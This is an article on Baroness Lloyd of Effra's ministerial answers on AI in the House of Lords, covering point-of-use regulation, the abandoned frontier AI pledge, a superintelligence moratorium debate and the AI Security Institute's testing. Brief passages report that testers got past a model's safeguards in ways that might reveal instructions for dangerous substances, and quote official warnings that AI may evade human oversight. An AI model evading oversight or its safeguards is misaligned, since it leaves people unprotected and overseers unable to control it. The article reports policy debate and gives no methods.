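# Baroness Lloyd of Effra on artificial intelligence in the House of Lords

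## Her career and her role in the government's AI policy

Liz Lloyd, Baroness Lloyd of Effra (born 1971), is a British Labour politician and a member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. She advised two Labour prime ministers, Tony Blair and Keir Starmer, before she became a junior minister in September 2025. Until July 2026 one of her departments was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). She was never the AI minister, but DSIT had only two ministers in the Lords, and Lloyd often replied when peers asked about AI.

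Many of the questions were about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests those models and researches their risks. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

### Before she was a minister

Lloyd graduated in law and history from Clare College, Cambridge, in 1993 and went to work for Blair the next year, when he became Labour leader. After he became prime minister, she served as his home affairs adviser and later worked on foreign policy in the Number 10 Policy Unit, the Downing Street staff who advise the prime minister. From 2005 to 2007 she was his deputy chief of staff and handled much of the domestic agenda.

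She then moved to Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. She headed public affairs there, ran the Tanzanian subsidiary from 2013 to 2015 and became group company secretary in 2016. In 2009 she became a trustee of the Tony Blair Governance Initiative, a charity that advised African governments, and later chaired its board.

In late 2024, some months after Labour returned to power, Lloyd went back to Number 10 as Starmer's director of policy delivery and innovation. The government published its main AI strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in January 2025, while she was in the post. No known document connects her with the plan or with any other technology policy of that period, and nothing earlier in her career suggests that she specialised in AI.

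### Ministerial posts and official duties

Lloyd took up three posts on 11 September 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*. She became a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, the most junior of the three ministerial ranks, in both DSIT and the Department for Business and Trade, and a government whip. Whips manage their party's votes, and in the Lords they also speak for departments that are short of ministers. Her peerage dates from 13 October 2025, so she could not sit or speak in Parliament for her first month in office.

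Her trade and whip posts ended on 12 June 2026 and her DSIT post on 22 July. She is now Minister for Space, Cyber and Regulatory Reform. According to her official biography, *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE*, she holds this post jointly in two departments created when the prime minister changed that month. She has held it in Business, Innovation, Science and Trade since 22 July and in Digital, Culture, Media and Sport since 23 July.

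Neither of the official lists of her duties includes AI. At DSIT she was Minister for Digital Economy, and the government's page for that post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Digital Economy)*, lists her responsibilities as cyber, telecoms, space, economic security, digital inclusion and skills, talent, and the Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit that helps regulators keep up with new technology. Her present list keeps space, cyber and the Regulatory Innovation Office and adds duties including insolvency and corporate governance. Her public engagements broadly matched the DSIT list. The programme in London Tech Week's *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE* lists her as speaking on cyber security, talent and space in June 2026.

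In the Lords she covered a much wider range of AI topics. On 29 January 2026 she closed a debate on superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives the text on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes Hansard, the official record of debates. On 26 March she took questions on the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for trying out AI products with some rules relaxed (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She replied to the debate on the AI Regulation Bill on 4 June. On 23 June she replied to a question on global governance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Between these appearances she gave written answers on autonomous AI agents, cyber security and AI in public services.

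Peers discussed AI legislation with a minister again on 16 July, six days before Lloyd's DSIT post ended. The transcript at Westminster Brief does not name the speakers, but peers refer to the minister as "she". The department's other Lords minister was a man, so the minister was probably Lloyd.

Lloyd also spoke for the government on subjects other than AI. These included the Employment Rights Bill, and on 10 June she replied to a Lords committee's report on home working (Parallel Parliament, *Working From Home (Home-based Working Committee Report)*, 2026). She covered this range mostly because DSIT had so few ministers in the Lords. In January 2026 it had two, Lloyd and the science minister, Lord Vallance, and each also served a second department (House of Lords Government Whips, *Ministers, Spokespersons and Whips in the House of Lords*, 2026). One of them, or a whip, had to be ready to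 defend anything DSIT did. Vallance had answered on AI before she arrived, for instance in May 2025 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

There is a little evidence that Lloyd worked on AI outside the chamber. In the debate of 4 June, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reprints, she told peers that earlier that week she had been at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, where the UK was "supporting the dissemination of principles for AI policy-making". She therefore represented British AI policy abroad at least once, though one conference does not show that this was a regular part of her job.

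### Narayan, Leong and the division of the work

Kanishka Narayan, the Labour MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, was the minister responsible for AI. In February 2026 he appeared before a parliamentary committee to answer questions on AI regulation, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). As an MP, he cannot speak in Lords debates, so colleagues there had to present the policy.

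Lloyd shared that job with Lord Leong, then a whip, and the record shows no sign that they divided AI by topic. Leong answered on AI skills on 3 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), although digital skills were on Lloyd's list and she had already taken her seat. On 8 January 2026 he closed a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. He then took questions on the country's preparedness for AI on 22 January and on superintelligence on 3 February, five days after Lloyd had closed a debate on superintelligence.

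Peers treated Lloyd and Leong as speaking for the same position. On 3 February, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones quoted to Leong what Lloyd had said the week before, that the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights sought "to establish a clear international baseline that grounds AI in our shared values". He asked when the UK would ratify it. Leong talked about work with the G7, the United Nations and others, but gave no date (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

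### The July 2026 reorganisation

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost at once. According to The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026), cyber policy and government digital services moved to Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and science moved to Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AI policy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work and supports the prime minister. Industry figures complained that DSIT's main strength had been having data, digital capability and AI in one place. A government spokesperson answered that each function now sat where it could "have the most direct impact". Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers raised the matter in an urgent question that same week.

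Narayan was given a bigger job. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the government's own notice, lists him as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in the Cabinet Office and in Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with the right to attend cabinet. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was the first AI minister to attend cabinet. Leong became a junior minister in the business department.

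It was more surprising that Lloyd kept her post, since Burnham had removed many of Starmer's allies and she had been close to Starmer. The Record suggests she stayed because she was steering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through the Lords, with line-by-line scrutiny due in September, and a replacement would have needed time to learn the bill.

Since then she has held no post in the department that runs AI policy. The best evidence of who now speaks on AI in the Lords is *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement of 12 October 2026 that Baroness Twycross, a Cabinet Office minister, made in the Lords the same day. An earlier statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), also reached the Lords on 7 September. This evidence is thin because a Lords minister making a written statement puts a colleague's text on the record and takes no questions.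 It shows which department is responsible, but not who would answer peers in an oral exchange.

Lloyd's cyber duties still touch on AI. In the October statement, Narayan wrote that ministers were considering how to strengthen the rules in her bill against AI-related risks, including loss of control. Vallance, who left the government in July, has returned to AI policy as chair of an AI taskforce that reports to the prime minister.

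### How the Lords questions a minister

Peers address their questions to the government as a whole, with the standard opening "To ask His Majesty's Government", and the government decides who will reply. The minister who replies answers for the entire government, which is why a minister for the digital economy took a question in July 2026 about who would regulate autonomous weapons.

An oral question lasts about ten minutes. The minister reads out a prepared answer to a question tabled in advance, and peers then ask follow-ups that the minister has not seen. On 22 January, eight peers questioned Leong (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Labour's Baroness Ritchie asked for a timetable for legislation on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Labour had promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models. Leong described a "proportionate, context-based approach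 to regulation" but offered no timetable, and the next peer asked about something else. The format favours ministers because each peer normally gets one follow-up, so a question that the minister sidesteps goes unanswered unless another peer presses it.

A question for short debate gives everyone more time to speak. It is a timed debate on a single question that ends with a minister's speech and no vote. The debate on 8 January took 52 minutes (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened it, eleven other peers spoke, most of them for about three minutes, and Leong's closing speech took the last thirteen. Peers can interrupt the closing speech, and Clement-Jones did so to ask whether regulating AI only where people use it left out the developers of general models. Leong conceded that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. He promised to write to peers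 whose points he had not reached.

Written questions put the least pressure on the minister, because anyone who finds a reply inadequate has to table another question or raise the matter in the chamber. A peer asked about the risks of autonomous AI agents on 9 February 2026, and Lloyd replied two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The House of Lords has no regular slot for AI. When Lord Nagaraju asked whether it might pilot one, the Senior Deputy Speaker, Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, replied on 14 October 2026 that existing procedures were flexible enough and that the responsible committee had no such plans (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). What ministers say about AI in the Lords therefore depends a good deal on what individual peers ask.

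### How far her words show her own views

British ministers are bound by collective responsibility: they may disagree in private, but once the government has settled a position, they must defend it in public or resign. If Lloyd had privately wanted an early law on frontier AI, she could not have told peers so while the government was declining to introduce one. Her defence of a policy is therefore good evidence of the government's position that day, but only weak evidence that she agreed with it. She may also have been persuaded by some of the objections she did not answer.

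Much of the wording is not hers either. Civil servants draft written answers and the opening reply to an oral question, and they prepare a brief for likely follow-ups. The minister approves the text and takes responsibility for it. An answer of 26 May 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), seems to reflect this process. It puts the potential gains from modernising public services at up to £45 billion a year, then protects the department from being held to a number by adding that a related estimate of savings from AI is "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving". On 16 July a minister, probably Lloyd, defended "context-specific regulation", nearly the same phrase Leong had used in January. An official most likely wrote the phrase, since two ministers used it almost word for word six months apart.

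Ministers' answers to follow-up questions are somewhat less scripted. Asked about autonomous weapons on 16 July, Baroness Lloyd admitted that she could not remember the name of the Ministry of Defence's guidance and said she would write. Her answer was plainly unscripted, but it didn't reveal her opinions. Leong did offer an opinion on 8 January, when Baroness Kidron pressed him after his main speech. He said "Personally, I think it will be very difficult" to cover everything in one AI bill, which still supported the government's position.

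Narayan, as the lead minister, has had more freedom than Lloyd to set the tone. Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports his complaint that politicians are too gloomy about AI. In a letter to a Commons committee chair, Narayan (2026) enclosed an article on AI regulation that he had written for the Times. Lloyd's known remarks on AI are nearly all replies on the government's behalf. Any views of her own are most likely to show where she departs from the standard wording or volunteers something the question did not require.

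## Regulating AI where it is used, and the promised law on powerful models

Lloyd based her answers about AI law on a policy of regulating AI at the point of use. Under this policy, existing regulators oversee AI where people use it, such as in medicine or finance, and no separate law governs how companies develop the models. But Labour had promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding regulation on the companies developing the most powerful models (the frontier AI pledge), and peers kept asking her what had happened to the pledge.

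### The argument for existing regulators

She gave her fullest defence of the policy on 4 June 2026, in a question for short debate on the case for a cross-sector AI law. Her argument starts from the claim that AI is "a general-purpose technology with a wide range of applications" (Hansard, 2026). One model might help a hospital to read scans and a bank to assess loans, but the possible harms would have little in common. Lloyd said that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors, the dangers to consumers and the state of competition between established firms and new entrants. A new AI regulator would have to learn all of this and would overlap with existing regulators. She made the point about overlap when discussing legal services, where she thought a single AI regulator would duplicate existing functions and create uncertainty.

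She also told peers on 17 November 2025 that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In June she gave two examples. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The GDPR, the main data protection law, applies to any organisation that feeds personal data into an AI system, whatever its sector. Regulators can also revise their guidance faster than Parliament can pass an act, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

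Regulating AI where it is used depends on regulators having enough staff and knowledge. On 26 January 2026 Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, asked Lloyd to assure the House that the existing structures were adequate. She replied that regulators "need to be equipped" and listed what the government was doing to equip them, as Hansard records. She described the work under way fairly, but did not assure him that the structures were adequate.

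### Letters, sandboxes and the AI Growth Lab

In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators and asked each to publish a plan for enabling safe AI-powered innovation. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, also received a request. In June, Lloyd described the letters as part of building up regulators' abilities. But the request was mainly about encouraging innovation, and she mentioned no penalty for regulators that produced poor plans.

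Lloyd told peers that the Regulatory Innovation Office, which was among her duties, gives regulators money for pilots, new routes to approval and regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Her example was a tool that the medicines regulator, the MHRA, is developing to analyse how drugs interact in heart patients. It was an odd choice because it shows a regulator using AI to assess medicines, but little about how anyone regulates AI. She had given better examples in January, when she cited the MHRA's sandbox for AI medical devices and the data protection regulator's guidance on AI.

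The government has proposed an AI Growth Lab that would work across sectors, because a sandbox run by one regulator cannot easily help a product that falls under several. In November 2025, Lloyd called it a new proposal and said it would let regulators collaborate. When she took an oral question on it on 26 March 2026, one peer welcomed it as "an excellent intervention" but pointed out that it would need primary legislation, according to Westminster Brief's *Baroness Lloyd of Effra*.

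The regulating for growth Bill, which the government announced in the King's Speech of May 2026, would provide powers of this kind. Lloyd said in June that it would create sandboxes across the whole economy, so that businesses could test products, prove what works and then expand. She said many statutes assume a human will always be in the vehicle or crewing the vessel. A company with a self-piloting ship may therefore be breaking a rule written without such ships in mind.

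Clement-Jones said the briefing notes to the King's Speech made clear that ministers could permanently disapply the law after a successful trial, and he objected to this as a "Henry VIII power grab". Henry VIII powers let ministers change acts of Parliament by regulation, with much less scrutiny than a bill receives. The government had not yet published the text, so he was objecting to a stated intention. Lloyd described the sandboxes as a controlled environment but did not respond to his point about what happens after a trial.

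These measures may well help British firms bring AI products to market. Labour had also promised to put a duty on companies that develop frontier models, and none of these measures does that.

### The frontier AI pledge and the missing consultation

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the government committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill for the session. Ministers then said they would consult before legislating.

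Vallance answered for DSIT on 21 July 2025, seven weeks before Lloyd took office. He said existing regulators should deal with most AI systems, but accepted that some aspects needed looking at "across AI generally", and gave this as the reason for consulting on legislation. According to UK Parliament's record, he also warned that it would be "very wrong to try to rush" a wider AI bill, though he plainly still expected one.

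| Date | Minister | What the minister said about a consultation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | Vallance | One bringing in "all the relevant parties will be launched" |
| 17 November 2025 | Lloyd | Parliament would hear about "the timings of any consultations" |
| 26 January 2026 | Lloyd | Peers would hear "should and when we bring forward a consultation" |
| 4 June 2026 | Lloyd | Nothing, although a Labour peer asked when it would start |

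In November Lloyd replied to Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who has campaigned for an AI law and had asked for dates for the consultation and the bill. She could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill". By saying "any", she treated what Vallance had promised as only a possibility, though her wording left open that the consultation was simply late.

Clement-Jones pressed harder on 26 January. He quoted the manifesto, said that 18 months had produced neither a consultation nor a draft law, and asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously. Lloyd pointed to the work of existing regulators and said that ministers would act where they needed to, as they had under the Online Safety Act. With the phrase "should and when", she cast doubt on whether a consultation would happen at all. She also repeated the standard ministerial line that the government does not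 speculate about legislation in future sessions of Parliament.

By June Lloyd could no longer use that line, because the King's Speech in May had set out the new session's programme, which included the regulating for growth Bill but no bill on frontier AI. Clement-Jones called the pledge "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lloyd neither accepted nor disputed that description. The promise weakened over eleven months, but the sequence does not show when ministers decided against the law or whether Lloyd had any part in the decision.

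### The debate of 4 June 2026

Holmes opened the June debate by arguing for one AI law covering every sector. He described young people whose job applications are rejected by software, and who never learn that AI was involved and have "little, if any, redress". He wanted Parliament to put principles such as transparency and accountability into statute, and businesses to appoint officers responsible for AI. He argued that this would not slow innovation, citing telecoms rules from earlier decades that he believed had helped that industry grow.

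Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, challenged Lloyd's premise that each sector is different. He listed problems AI raises for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias, copyright and automatic decision-making, and said they were exactly the same elsewhere. One set of principles could therefore guide everyone, with adjustments for each sector. If he is right, Lloyd's case is weaker, because sector regulators would each be solving the same problem and might reach different answers.

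Supporters of a law also cited polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. Holmes told peers in November that 72% of those surveyed would feel more comfortable with AI if it were specifically regulated. In June Clement-Jones added that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and that 48% rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries. The first two figures are strong evidence that people want someone to oversee AI, but the third is short of a majority. As the peers quoted them, none of the figures shows whether people would prefer a new regulator to existing ones with more money and stronger powers.

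Two Labour peers argued for something closer to their party's pledge. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden compared AI to nuclear technology, since both have civil and military uses, but noted that private companies are developing AI while governments ran the early nuclear laboratories. She put four questions to Lloyd:

- When would the consultation start?
- Would the government consider regulating at the point of development?
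- Would it require testing of high-risk AI before release?
- Did it accept the case for an oversight body?

She said that the United States had just made such testing compulsory. Lord Taylor of Warwick, a non-affiliated peer, called the same American scheme voluntary and urged the UK to go further.

Lord Watson of Invergowrie asked Lloyd why the government had dropped the pledge for "a weaker approach". His main example was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The danger arose when the company built the model, before any bank or hospital had used it. Watson said that another developer might put profit first and release something similar, and that the UK should not have to rely on companies choosing well.

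Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, drew the opposite lesson from Mythos. He took Anthropic's decision to send the model to AISI for testing as proof that companies have a commercial reason to care about safety. The episode shows that one company acted cautiously on one occasion. Watson had already granted this, but he worried that the next company might not do the same.

Young also argued that regulation would favour rich incumbents, who can afford compliance departments, over "scrappy upstarts". That is a serious objection to the broad law Holmes wanted, but a much weaker one to the pledge, which would have applied only to a handful of the richest developers. In November Lord Ranger of Northwood, another Conservative, had said that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the formation of AI companies and could cost a firm up to €500,000 a year for high-risk systems. Lloyd told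 him he had made "an extremely good point" about how the UK regulates. Like Young's argument, his figures count more against a broad law than against the pledge. The EU's high-risk category depends largely on what a system is used for, so those costs are little guide to the effects of a law aimed at frontier developers.

Lord Markham, who spoke for the Conservatives, feared that rules would leave Britain weaker than countries and terrorist groups that ignored them. He thought it impossible for one regulator to cover business, health, education, defence and the media, and preferred to make each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. This was close to Lloyd's position, yet Markham said he did not know what the government's approach was.

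Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, also opposed a single AI regulator, but he wanted a short act that would require existing regulators to apply common principles. Although he and Holmes disagreed about a single regulator, both wanted Parliament to write the principles into law. Young was the only speaker to reject more domestic regulation outright, but he favoured international rules agreed with the United States.

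### Her answers to Harper and Holmes

Lloyd sat down with seven minutes left, and Harper used the time to say that he had not heard the government explain why it had changed its approach. He invited her to do so. Lloyd repeated that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand their sectors, and gave this as the reason for the government's approach. She added the examples of the Online Safety Act and the GDPR.

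This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it does not explain the change. When the government was still promising a law, it already believed that existing regulators should handle most AI. Vallance said both in a single answer in July 2025. Something else must have changed by June 2026, but Lloyd did not say what.

Her argument also does not cover the models the pledge was about. She said that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and in January she had said "the vast majority". A law on a few frontier developers would concern the rest. AI's many uses are a good reason to let a medicines regulator judge medical AI, but they have little bearing on whether the developer of a model like Mythos should have to test it before release.

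One argument for Lloyd's position is that sector regulators put pressure on developers indirectly. If hospitals may buy only systems that meet the MHRA's standards, developers who want that business must meet them. This pressure depends on the customer being regulated, so it does not help when a criminal uses a model to attack a network. In her speech Lloyd acknowledged that Mythos was a significant advance in AI's cyber abilities, and she responded with monitoring by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre and guidance for businesses. Those steps are sensible, but neither body can order a developer to withhold a model.

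Holmes then asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how a citizen who meets AI in health, tax and benefits could expect consistent treatment. Lloyd gave a proper answer to the second part. She said consistency is "not always" the first principle, because regulators have different statutory objectives. An energy regulator must think about cutting carbon emissions, for instance, and others must put consumers or growth first. Her reply implies accepting some inconsistency in order to have rules that fit each sector, and a government can defend that choice.

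Lloyd did not answer the first part. Holmes's own example of automated hiring shows why it matters, since recruitment has no powerful regulator of its own. Data protection and equality law cover rejected applicants, so the gap is only partial. But applicants who don't know that AI made the decision are unlikely to use either, and Lloyd named no body that would act for them.

In the chamber, Lloyd also did not answer Alexander's questions about the consultation, compulsory testing and an oversight body. She had about fifteen minutes to respond to seventeen other speakers, and she promised to write to anyone she had missed.

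### Government policy since July 2026

Under Burnham, ministers talked more openly about new law. In a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was examining how its regulatory framework needed to respond to AI. Ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left room for a frontier AI law without promising one. Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

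Narayan went a little further on 12 October in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said "We will legislate wherever necessary", but added that the government would not rely on law alone. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until it created inspectors in 1833. The comparison supports spending on expertise such as AISI's, though those inspectors had a law to enforce. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* reported that Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Carrillo, 2026). No British law on frontier AI required developers to follow that instruction.

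The closest thing to a new power over developers appeared in Lloyd's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In June she told peers that the bill covered all hazards and did not single out particular technologies, but on 19 October the government tabled an amendment about AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and detailed regulations would follow consultation with industry.

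Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She argued that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then inspect the developer wherever it was based, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. On her reading, the clause would cover some of the companies the pledge was aimed at, but only through their role in essential services, so it would fall well short of a general law on frontier AI.

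The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority and to which Narayan had written, wanted much more. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, it found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It listed ten gaps, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models for testing, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop a release. The committee did not think that one broad act would be enough, and recommended combining targeted rules with a duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for users, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

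Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that he told the BBC Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, a day after the head of MI6 had called for such testing to become normal practice. In EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), he defends the same reliance on sector regulators that Lloyd had defended in June.

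His reason differed from hers and addresses the pledge more directly. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and they could respond to a British law by releasing their models late in Britain or not at all. Smith cites some evidence for this from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, and the figure for the EU, which has its AI Act, is only four points higher. A British law might therefore reduce access somewhat, but these numbers do not suggest that it would cut the country off. Nor do they show that ministers let the pledge lapse before June because they feared losing access.

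The government is now focusing mainly on an international agreement. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the government will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before those talks finish. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can already set the terms for any AI sold in Britain.

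## Superintelligence, the AI Security Institute and British AI capacity

Many of the peers who wanted a law on frontier AI were worried about what the models might become. Lloyd first addressed superintelligence in a written answer on 7 November 2025, to a peer who had asked whether the government had assessed the risk it posed to national security. She wrote that there was considerable debate about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to UK Parliament. Five days later she used the same sentence, which was probably the department's agreed line, to answer another peer's question about powers over superintelligent systems.

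### The oral question of 26 January 2026

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked in January how the government planned to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. In her prepared answer, Lloyd called superintelligence "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable" (Hansard). This was a little more sceptical than her written answers, since she now raised the possibility that nobody could build such a system. She said that AISI would watch for signs that developers were approaching superintelligence, and that existing regulators would use AISI's findings.

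Hunt responded with warnings from two government bodies. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had spoken of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". AISI had written that, in the worst case, unintended behaviour by AI could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Hunt quoted no estimate from either body of how likely this was. But both advise ministers, so Lloyd could hardly dismiss them. She said the government took AISI's research very seriously, and then returned to regulation at the point of use.

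Her most interesting answer was to Lord St John of Bletso, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), who asked what risks superintelligence posed to the economy and jobs. Lloyd named no such risks, but said that AISI was tracking abilities "that would test the limits of human control", and called this one of the most pertinent questions about superintelligence. St John had not asked about control, so her answer may show what she thought mattered. But she made much the same point from the despatch box three days later, so it may simply have been in her brief.

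### Hunt's case for a moratorium

On 29 January Hunt opened a question for short debate on an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for its support, and said he was "no Luddite". Parallel Parliament (2026) has the full debate.

Hunt began by citing a warning that week from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that powerful AI might enable individuals to make biological weapons capable of killing millions. He also repeated AISI's warning about loss of control. He argued that AI companies could not be expected to slow down by themselves, because each felt it had to move faster while its competitors did. He said armed forces had a similar motive to hurry, but no country would gain from losing control of its military systems or infrastructure, so all had a reason to negotiate.

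Hunt answered the charge of naivety with precedents. The superpowers had agreed a nuclear treaty in the 1980s, and over 98% of countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. That condition supports Hunt's view that nobody will stop alone, though it also means many parties would have to agree first.

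Other peers argued that the proposal was impractical. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States under President Trump would probably obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. Lord Markham pointed out that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they require large, visible plants, and argued that superintelligent AI would be easier to hide. He also feared a "one-sided moratorium", which Hunt had not proposed.

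Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, accepted that a ban would be hard to agree and harder to enforce, but saw no alternative. Clement-Jones, from the same party, argued that regulation at the point of use would fail for superintelligence, because it is too late to control how anyone uses a system once it is more intelligent than its regulator.

### Lloyd's reply on 29 January

Closing the debate, Lloyd began with existing regulators and said that the government was prepared to take further action, but that she could not speculate about legislation. She then argued that policy should rest on evidence, some of it from AISI's testing, because nobody can be sure how AI will develop over the next five, ten or 20 years. She said the UK was also working with other countries because AI crosses borders. She did not use the word "moratorium" or "superintelligence".

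Uncertainty is a good reason to pay for research, but it doesn't settle whether to wait. Hunt had given the example of the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on human embryo experiments in the 1980s, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. Lloyd could have replied that a treaty has to define what it bans, and that experts disagree about what counts as superintelligence, whereas an embryo's age is easy to measure. She had raised the problem of definition on 26 January but did not use it against the moratorium.

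The international work Lloyd listed was also much weaker than what Hunt wanted. It included a United Nations dialogue and scientific panel, a network on testing methods, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. She did not say that any of these would limit what a company may build. In June she described the convention as flexible and said it created no new human rights obligations, according to UK Parliament.

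She ended by arguing that Britain should aim to be a global leader in developing and using AI. "This is the way that will keep us safest of all", she said, because the country's resilience depended on being competitive and "it matters who influences and builds the models". *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported this as the government's way of dismissing Hunt's proposal.

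The argument holds against a pause by Britain alone, which would leave the country more dependent on foreign developers, but not against an international moratorium, under which Britain's competitors would stop too. Hunt complained that the race continues because every company and country feels safer by staying ahead, and Lloyd applied the same reasoning to Britain. Leading in AI would also do little to protect Britain if a system built elsewhere escaped human control.

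A better version of her argument is that a country with real expertise would have more influence over an international agreement, which Hunt wanted Britain to take the lead in seeking. But Lloyd didn't say that the government would seek a moratorium, now or later. Neville-Jones and Tarassenko made stronger objections that Lloyd did not raise herself.

### What she said about AISI

Lloyd relied on AISI more than on any other body when peers raised the dangers of AI. She most often cited the number of models it had tested. On 17 November 2025 she said it had tested "more than 30 frontier models", including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Hansard). She again said more than 30 on 29 January 2026, and "over 30" on 4 June. By then AISI had also tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, so the total must have risen. The figure was still true in June, but peers could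 not tell from it how much testing AISI had done since November, how thorough the tests were or how many took place before release.

She also said that developers used AISI's findings to improve their safeguards. In June she named Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that had made changes, but did not say what they had changed. Peers questioned that claim on 16 June, when they discussed two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. One peer described Fable as Mythos with guardrails. The UK Parliament transcript does not name the speakers, but the minister was probably Lloyd.

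She told the House that AISI was one of only a few organisations to have tested both models before their release. A peer replied that AISI had found ways around the safeguards, including weaknesses that might reveal instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this, and said the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

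By the time of this exchange the US government had intervened, and the minister confirmed that both models were unavailable worldwide. If the peer's account is right, AISI found a serious problem before launch, but it took American legal powers to remove the models. This shows that companies can decline to act on AISI's advice, though it doesn't disprove Lloyd's claim that they often do act on it.

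Her other claims about AISI were more modest. She said it supported the Alignment Project, a group of funders distributing £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. She also said it shared its evidence with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Those links have led to joint guidance from AISI and the NCSC on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI.

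Since December 2025 AISI had also co-ordinated the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which governments work on better ways to test AI. When Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, asked whether Britain was making full use of its power to bring countries together, Lloyd cited this role and recent trade deals. A minister told peers on 16 July that the network had met the week before. However, the network works on how to test models, while Camrose had asked about leading the world on safety.

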